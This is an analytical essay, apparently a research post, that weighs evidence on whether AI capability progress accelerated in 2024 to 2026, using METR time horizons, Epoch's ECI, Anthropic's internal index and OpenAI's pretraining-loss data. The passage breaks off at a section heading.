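METR's researchers already suspected in early 2025 that the time horizon was growing faster than their original estimate of one doubling every seven months. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) split the record into periods. The latest figure in the table comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

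| Period or estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, from 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 almost doubles the slope on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI fitted joined lines to time-horizon data through late 2025 and found a smaller change, of about 40%, in October 2024.

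Analysts disagree about what this record shows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalyzes METR's 15 frontier models and proposes an alternative to exponential growth, even though METR's straight-line fit on a logarithmic axis had an R² of 0.98. The high R² doesn't settle the question, because the horizon grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and almost any rising curve would account for most of that growth, whether or not it bends near the end. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data are not enough to distinguish between the candidate growth curves.

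A forecast made before the models came out is better evidence than another curve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the reasoning. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the pace might have risen, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. According to Faisal, METR found in November that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon is twice what the old trend implied. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the old seven-month doubling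 time now looks hard to defend.

### Running out of hard tasks

The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, a problem that had been growing all year. To find a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond most of them, and its position depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls.

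A model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.9 with each doubling of task length, its horizon is about 5 hours. The horizon is about 13 hours if they fall by 0.6, and about 45 hours if they fall by 0.4. A few successes or failures on the longest tasks can move the slope within that range. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra notes. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, whom Understanding AI quotes. The newsletter concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artifact.

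METR had tried to prevent the problem in January, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. However, only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new set had measured human completion times, and the rest had estimates. The revision also changed the trend slightly, so it can account for part of the difference between an old and a new doubling time.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative modeling assumptions lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. This is enough to change a short trend. If the horizon appears to double every four months for a year, lowering the last point by 35% lengthens the doubling time to about five months. A change of that size could considerably reduce the estimated acceleration since 2024, but could not remove it.

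The November update adds tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The longer tasks should bring the 50% point back within range, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with human time beyond about a day. If it flattens there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, models will pass quickly through that range and the plot will bend upward without any change in the pace of progress. If it steepens, a real acceleration could look like a slowdown.

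The fast progress may not extend to open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether the models' judgment is improving slowly or just started from a lower level.

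### What the two reanalyses do to the slope

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt the slope of the time-horizon plot, but it matters less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks. Once rescaled to fit METR's axis, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons, with an R² of 0.996.

This is because METR's method also uses all the tasks, and difficulty rises evenly enough over the whole range that a flat stretch in one part barely changes the result. The corrected horizons differ from METR's mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. It is therefore safer to read METR's plot as a curve of general ability at software tasks than as a literal record of task lengths. On that reading, the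 slope is unchanged, including the faster stretch since 2024.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the doubling time, and the acceleration remained. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone suggest. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the acceleration since 2024 has cut it by almost half. The main remaining doubt is that METR may have used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which has not been tested. This would affect the newest models most, so it could produce a bend.

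### Whether both metrics could share an artifact

Neither reanalysis addresses a broader objection about how benchmarks are made and how companies use them. Benchmark makers usually want their questions to be hard for current models, so they may discard the ones those models can answer. Suppose that two equally capable models would each solve half of a pool of questions, but not exactly the same half. If the makers discard everything the first model solves, it scores zero on the remaining questions, while the second still solves some of them and so appears to be a large advance. A period with many new benchmarks of this kind could look like a period of rapid progress.

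Companies also train for the sort of work that benchmarks measure. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, notes that most of METR's tasks in the decisive range were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which OpenAI openly targeted in its coding models. The range had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. This could happen without any company having METR's plot in mind, simply because customers wanted the same skills.

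On this view, we shouldn't treat the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence. They cover largely the same frontier models, and both give a lot of weight to programming. Epoch warns that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML shows no bend, which is what one would expect if training for particular tasks had produced the acceleration.

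Part of the reply is that the models have not simply memorized the answers. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and METR reports that models typically do about as well when the public ones are left out. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its 50% horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks, though METR thought the public-task scores behind the difference were legitimate.

Tuning models to benchmarks could have caused the 2024 bend only if the bias it adds to scores began growing faster that year. A bias that raises every model's score by the same amount moves the trend line up without changing its slope, and a bias that grows steadily makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. Companies were competing on benchmarks well before 2024, so the existence of tuning alone doesn't explain the bend.

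That reply doesn't answer one version of the objection, because training did change in the months when the trend bent. Companies put much more reinforcement learning into post-training and applied it to tasks with checkable answers. A model that gets better at programming because its developer trained it on programming really is better at programming, but the objection casts doubt on inferring a gain in general AI capability from that improvement. I think the evidence establishes a bend in software and mathematics fairly well, but leaves open whether there was one in other areas.

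Some critics say that even the software trend is misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Extending the METR trend through the ECI gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes for real research work. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

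The gap in level is partly due to the demanding 80% threshold. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon will be very short however capable it is. The threshold doesn't explain the slow growth, which is the more relevant finding here, but that finding comes from only four months of data from one company. Ideally, the objection would be tested with a measure that companies cannot raise by practicing benchmark-like tasks. Pretraining loss comes closest, and it bends at a different time.

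### The frontier in late 2026

For most of the summer of 2026, the public frontier was below the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 had set the ECI record of 162.5 in June and still held it on September 1, when the line had reached 165.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9.

Epoch's line gives 167.9 for that day, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it. Epoch also published a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter, which combines the uncertainty in the line with the usual scatter of models around it. On November 9 the interval runs from 164.4 to 173.9, and Fable 5.2 is right at the upper limit. If the trend had not changed, a record-setter would exceed that limit about one time in 20. This suggests that the trend may have changed, but analysts check every new record against it,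 and sooner or later one will look exceptional by chance.

On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score of 174, which makes it less likely that the first score was a fluke. The two scores aren't fully independent, since both depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard enough to separate the models. If those benchmarks make the top of the scale too wide, both scores are too high. Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. GPT-5.2 went from 152.0 in the December 2025 data to 153.3 in the September 2026 data. A revision of that size would put Fable 5.2 comfortably inside the interval or clearly outside it, depending on the direction.

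Even if the score is exactly right, more than one trend could explain it. The frontier would be at 174 in November if it had jumped by 6 points and kept its old slope, or if its slope had doubled to 28 points a year in June. Scores from the next few months should help to tell these apart. The old trend line will reach 174 by mid-April 2027, so if Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were one-offs, the record should still be about 174 then. It should be near 180 if the jump was lasting, and near 186 if the slope doubled.

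## One company's internal index: Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far above the company's own trend. Nobody could tell whether this was a one-time jump or a bend that later models would continue. The same question came up for the whole industry seven months later with Claude Fable 5.2. The answer for Anthropic changed as its later models arrived, partly because METR could include some that the company had not released.

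### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's implementation of the ECI and combined its own test results with public scores, including Epoch's scores for other companies' models, in one dataset. A single fit to this dataset estimates the difficulty of every benchmark. The April version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have both internal and public results, so the two sets of scores are only weakly linked. Anthropic therefore gave its version a separate name, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), and warned against comparing its scores with public ECI scores.

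A model can run with or without written reasoning, and at several levels of effort. Anthropic scored each setting as if it were a separate model and used the highest score for the trend.

Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. It used the capability tests its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Staff presumably track the skills they are trying to improve, so the AECI may well rise faster than the models' other abilities. As with the industry's benchmarks in 2024, a constant bias of this kind would not bend the trend, but a new effort to train the tracked skills could.

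There were also few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. Because the ECI's curve flattens near the top, going from 95% to 97% on a benchmark counts for more than six times as much as going from 50% to 52%. A few questions can therefore change a very strong model's AECI substantially.

To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Mythos Preview's error bars were large, but they are probably still too narrow because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data produces only half the spread that a fresh sample of benchmarks would. The AECI is not a simple average, but the overlap should affect it in a similar way.

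### The first slope ratios

Anthropic fitted two joined lines to its frontier, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 AECI points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The later slope in the Opus 4.6 fit depends entirely on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6.

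The company also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result held. It reported that the slope ratio was relatively stable but gave no figures. Such checks can show that the high score doesn't come from a few odd benchmarks, but not whether the next model will continue the new slope. Anthropic acknowledged that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models." It did conclude that AI assistance had not caused the bend.

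Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 adds Opus 4.6 to the early part of the record, but the early slope barely changes, from 15.5 to 15.7. This suggests that Opus 4.6 was close to the old trend line and that the frontier left that line only with Mythos Preview. If the slope had already doubled in October 2025, Opus 4.6 should have been about 5 points above the old line by February.

### Claude Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

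Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card compares both models with a straight line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars of the historical trend. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

A jump of 5.8 points would produce slope ratios like those in the first system card even if the underlying slope had not changed. The formula in the earlier worked example gives a ratio of about 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6 and 2.2 for one at Opus 4.5. In April, the evidence for a bend was therefore no stronger than the evidence for a single exceptional model.

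A larger model size could also explain a jump. Mythos was a new family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. A company that adds a larger size gets a capability gain that it can repeat only by adding a still larger one. On this reading, the Opus models kept improving at their usual pace while the frontier moved from Opus to Mythos.

Opus 4.7 supports this reading to some extent. It belongs to the same family as the earlier record-setters, so it can be compared directly with them. If the Opus family's pace of improvement had doubled when Opus 4.5 came out, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 5 points above the old line instead of 1. A measurement fault that inflated the scores of all recent models is also less likely, because it would have raised Opus 4.7's score too.

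But Opus 4.7's score is much weaker evidence about a recent change. If the pace had doubled at Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 would have been 2.6 points above the line instead of 1.0, a difference too small to detect with errors of a couple of points. A smaller model's score also isn't evidence of how fast the largest models will improve. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not move the frontier and has no effect on the slope ratio.

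Opus 4.7 may also have needed help from Mythos to stay on the Opus family's earlier trend. Companies often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on Mythos's outputs, the Opus family might have fallen below its trend without that training, and its steady progress would not be independent of Mythos's gain.

### The August risk report

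By August 2026 Anthropic no longer doubted that its research had sped up, but the size of the speedup was still in question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been a more informative description than "less than 2".

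That seems right, because given the errors in all these measurements, an estimate of 1.97 is no evidence that the true value is below 2. Whether the value reached 2 mattered only because Anthropic's rules attach consequences to a doubling. Those rules also require AI to be a plausible cause, so the report's factor of 2 isn't simply a slope ratio. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion, that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low.

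### METR's estimate with unreleased models

METR published the next estimate of the slope in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

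| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026, across three breakpoints | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| METR, November 2026, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the steeper slope in METR's main analysis. The interval includes 2, so it can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying because it shows how much the ratio can change with different but defensible analysis choices, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no bend.

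One such choice is the baseline, which can determine whether the slope appears to have doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user's collection of short posts, uses a recent slope of about 29 AECI points a year, taken from METR's chart. That is 1.8 times the old slope of 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card, but 2.1 times the 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. Anthropic published those two figures for the same period nine days apart.

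METR's overall judgment was slightly less precise than the 1.9 figure. Most of the staff involved thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a way to check success. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The judgment also drew on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the AECI is the main evidence outsiders can examine.

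Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models had put the ratio at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. An estimate based on the strongest evidence to date should include those models. But an unreleased model has no release date, so the analyst has to use another date, such as when staff first used it. If a chart placed older models at their release and new ones at their first internal use, a six-week gap between first use and release, as with Mythos Preview, would shorten the most recent year by about an eighth and steepen its slope by about 13%.

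The chart also has fewer independent data points than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models, which METR labels Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models. dprkay takes each unreleased model and its public counterpart to be different versions built on the same pretrained base. The pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new slope. If dprkay is right, each pair provides little more evidence about the trend than one model would.

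### Why the ratio is lower with all developers' models

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Bot Mutiny both describe the figure in roughly those words, which are ambiguous. It could be a new estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration, on a scale recalculated with other companies' models. But the AECI already used other companies' models to set its scale, so the figure more likely compares how fast the frontier across all developers advanced before and after October 2025.

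According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. In that case, part of the later rise reflects ability the models already had, and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then exaggerate their ability, and the combined figure would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

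If the 1.4 does describe the combined frontier, the two figures could also both be correct. For example, the leading company might gain 20 points a year throughout, while a second company gains 14 a year until October 2025 and 28 a year afterward. If the second company draws level with the leader just as it speeds up, the combined frontier goes from 20 points a year to 28, a ratio of 1.4, although the second company has doubled its pace.

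Something like this may have happened. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), that the industry-wide bend of 2024 was a bend in OpenAI's progress. OpenAI sped up and took the lead, so its trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic's slope did not change this way in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time, and the industry's pace did not double twice.

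Revenue gives a simpler example of the same effect. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

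nostalgebraist also points out that Anthropic's bend is visible on the ordinary public ECI. This is important because it means that the bend does not depend on Anthropic's private choice of benchmarks. The public data are sparse and noisy, though, and a break in late 2025 is hard to reconcile with an AECI on which Opus 4.6 was still near the old line in February. One of the two indexes may have the date wrong by a few months, which would not be surprising given how imprecise breakpoint dates are.

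### Why a jump alone no longer fits

The models that came after Mythos Preview are important for distinguishing a jump from a bend. A jump alone would have left them about 5.8 points above the old trend line, while a bend would have kept widening the gap.

The table shows how far above the old line the frontier would be under three simple histories, assuming an old slope of 15 points a year. In the bend history, the slope becomes 1.9 times the old one in October 2025. In the mixed history, the frontier jumps 5.8 points in April 2026 and then rises at 1.63 times the old slope.

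| History | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Bend only | 6.8 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 27.0 |
| Jump and milder bend | 5.8 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 20.0 |

In April 2026 the three histories were within a point of each other, so Anthropic had no way to choose between them. By October, a lasting bend would have put the frontier about 8 points higher than a jump alone would, and an error of a couple of points could not easily hide that difference.

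Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still support a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay, who expected to find a substantial jump, agrees that METR's data are evidence against there being only a jump. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they are looking at the same chart, and any fault in the newest AECI scores would mislead them both.

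### A jump followed by a milder bend

METR's evidence counts against a pure jump, but there may still have been a jump along with a steeper slope. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, including without the trend lines, with only public models, and with only Opus models. When the smaller Sonnet models were left out, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well.

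A new model probably takes time to affect later ones, since researchers must learn to use it and training runs are long. dprkay therefore drew another version in which the slope changes ten weeks after the first internal version of Mythos Preview. The new slope was 1.69 times the old one. The result hardly depends on the delay, so a milder bend of 1.6 to 1.7 is not just the result of choosing a convenient breakpoint.

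dprkay redrew the charts but gives no statistical measure of how well each version fits, and a line with a free jump will always fit at least as well as one without. But the jump also explains why Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were near the old line while Mythos Preview was far above it, which a single bend in October 2025 does not. On the AECI evidence alone, a jump followed by a milder bend therefore looks at least as plausible as METR's single change of slope.

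The Opus models had seemed to confirm a one-time jump in April, but by autumn they were improving faster than the Mythos models. With the Mythos models excluded, dprkay's recent trend rises 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The later Opus models could be catching up through distillation from Mythos, but dprkay considers this only a partial explanation because Opus 5.5 and the unreleased Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

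dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace has now roughly doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The frontier would then be following a curve, and any single slope ratio would be an average over a period in which the pace kept rising. METR's 1.9 would be too high for the spring and might be too low for the months ahead.

dprkay also takes seriously the possibility that the pattern is only noise, since the error bars are very large and people were already expecting an acceleration. Another of dprkay's concerns is that indexes like the AECI may tend to produce straight lines. Developers make new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies train models in response to the latest benchmarks. Such a tendency could hide a gradual acceleration or make it look like a sudden change between two straight lines.

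METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay first took this as a reason to leave out a one-time jump, but notes that METR may have meant only the change in slope. A larger model could have produced a one-time gain even if training compute kept growing at its usual rate, for example if Anthropic had used less compute than the trend implied for the Opus models in between.

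### What would separate the two readings

New frontier models will only slowly help analysts distinguish the single bend from the mixed history. In the table, the two are 3 points apart in October 2026, 5 in April 2027 and 7 in October 2027. With errors of about 2 points in each score, analysts would need several more models, and probably most of 2027, to tell a slope ratio of 1.9 from a jump followed by a ratio of 1.63.

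Anthropic could find out sooner whether the trend bent or jumped by testing older models. If it bent, the frontier should have risen steadily above the old trend line between October 2025 and April 2026, whereas if it jumped, the frontier should have stayed on that line until the jump. The company presumably has several unreleased versions from that period, and testing them, along with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on its newer and harder benchmarks would narrow the error bars. If Opus 4.6 turned out to be 4 or 5 points above the old trend, the case for a separate jump would be much weaker.

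The next few Opus models would also help show whether Anthropic's progress is still speeding up. Opus has been gaining almost 35 points a year, while Mythos has been gaining 27 to 29. At those rates, the smaller Opus models would close the April gap of about 5 points in seven to ten months and then overtake the larger Mythos models. If Opus instead slows to the pace of Mythos, its recent speed was mostly catching up. If Mythos speeds up, the pace of Anthropic's progress is still rising, and a single breakpoint is the wrong way to describe the trend.

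## Pretraining loss: the break in OpenAI's curve in 2026

The ECI, Anthropic's AECI and METR's time horizon all depend on which tasks their makers chose and how hard companies trained for such tasks. Pretraining loss depends much less on either. OpenAI published its own loss record on November 22, 2026. The curve bends sharply in early 2026, when the capability indices show no bend.

### What loss measures well and what it leaves out

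OpenAI's chief scientist released the data in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. Such a predictor is also a compressor, because a file takes up less space if a program can guess most of what comes next. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict, and so compress, text.

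Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the last word after seeing the first three. If the probability is 40%, the word counts as 0.92 in the average, and if it is 90%, the word counts as only 0.11. Researchers also call this average "log-perplexity".

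A benchmark stops being informative when models approach 100%, but loss can keep falling as long as the text contains patterns the model has missed. Nobody has to pick tasks or decide what counts as a correct answer, since the model predicts each token and the text supplies the correct one. It is also easier to keep the test text out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, OpenAI had already turned to loss on its own internal code when it developed GPT-4.5, because public benchmark questions often appear in training data. OpenAI kept that code out of the training data.

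Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from written reasoning, just as it doesn't reflect gains from post-training. The model must predict each token of the test text without writing out any reasoning first, even though such reasoning can help it solve hard problems.

The choice of text also matters, since a loss measured on code mainly reflects how well the model predicts code. A model can also have a high loss for a reason that has little to do with its capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

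Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total loss of 900. A second tokenizer with longer tokens cuts the same file into 900 tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its loss per token is now 1.00 because each token contains more text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

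### Why the curve should flatten

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes how smoothly it depends on the size of the model, the amount of training text and the compute. On logarithmic axes the relation is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, which is why developers can train a series of small models and forecast the loss of a far more expensive one. A common way to write the law for compute is:

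L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because some of the text is unpredictable, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives to a variable. A and α are constants that developers estimate from their smaller runs. Better algorithms act like extra compute, so C can stand for effective compute.

Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, that part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. The table uses invented constants: a floor of 0.5, a starting loss of 0.9, α = 0.1, and effective compute that grows ninefold a year.

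| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | |
| 1 | 9 | 0.821 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.758 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.707 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 0.666 | 0.041 |

The loss falls about half as much in the fourth year as in the first, although the developer's effort grows just as fast in both. The same drop in loss therefore takes more effort later on, and steady progress in compute and algorithms would never make the loss curve steeper.

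### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested base models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Their perplexities were about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, which means that they were as uncertain as if they were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (geometric mean).

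That forecast is hard to evaluate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and describes the curve. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

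GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached by making a model bigger.

### How much steeper the curve became

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The yearly reduction in perplexity grew from about 2% to 14%. The fit excludes the internal model.

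The exact ratio means little because the early slope is close to zero, so a small change in that slope changes the ratio a lot. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by about 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5 and the break. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Nearly all of the early slope may come from the oldest model on the chart, and a chart that started at GPT-4 could give a far higher ratio. A chart of only the models that set records would probably give a lower one, since GPT-4.5 would count for more. METR puts the speedup at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

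Because the two fitted lines have to meet at the break, the fit also shows any sudden jump as a steeper slope. If OpenAI moved to a much better base model in the spring of 2026 and improved it slowly afterward, the second line would still be steep. About nine months of data after the break is too little to distinguish a large one-time step from faster steady improvement.

The scaling law gives another reason to look closely at the years before the break, whose slope needs explaining at least as much as the later one. At a given loss, the slope is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute, whatever the floor and the exponent are, so a slope seven times as steep needs a logarithm seven times as large. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing ninefold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow several millionfold a year afterward,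 which is absurd. With the invented constants above, the earlier fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to growth of only about 1.7-fold a year, and the later fall of 0.156 to about 50-fold. The later growth is very fast, but the earlier growth is oddly slow for a leading AI company in those years.

### A backlog released at once

One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for not including it. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud then arrived around March 2026, within a month of METR's breakpoint. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research progress arriving at the same time.

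In gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research. It then used a compute overhang, meaning computing power it had acquired but not yet used for larger pretraining runs. gw puts the gap between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra at five to six months. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so there was time for at least one more, larger run.

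The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fits this well. So does OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model as bringing together years of research in pretraining and other areas, though companies often say such things about new products. A developer can also choose to keep loss flat by using each improvement in its methods to make the next base model smaller and cheaper to run. When it later returns to larger models, the accumulated gains appear in the loss all at once.

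Catching up also makes the overall pace look much less dramatic. Loss fell by 0.15, or about 0.04 a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model at 0.76 by November 2026. That is almost twice the slope of METR's first line but about a quarter of the second's. OpenAI could have reached the same loss without a sharp break by improving its base models evenly over those years.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened. The account explains why loss could fall quickly for a while, but it doesn't establish how much of the work people did. Researchers may have finished a two-year backlog in months because AI wrote much of the code.

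### A fault in the measurement

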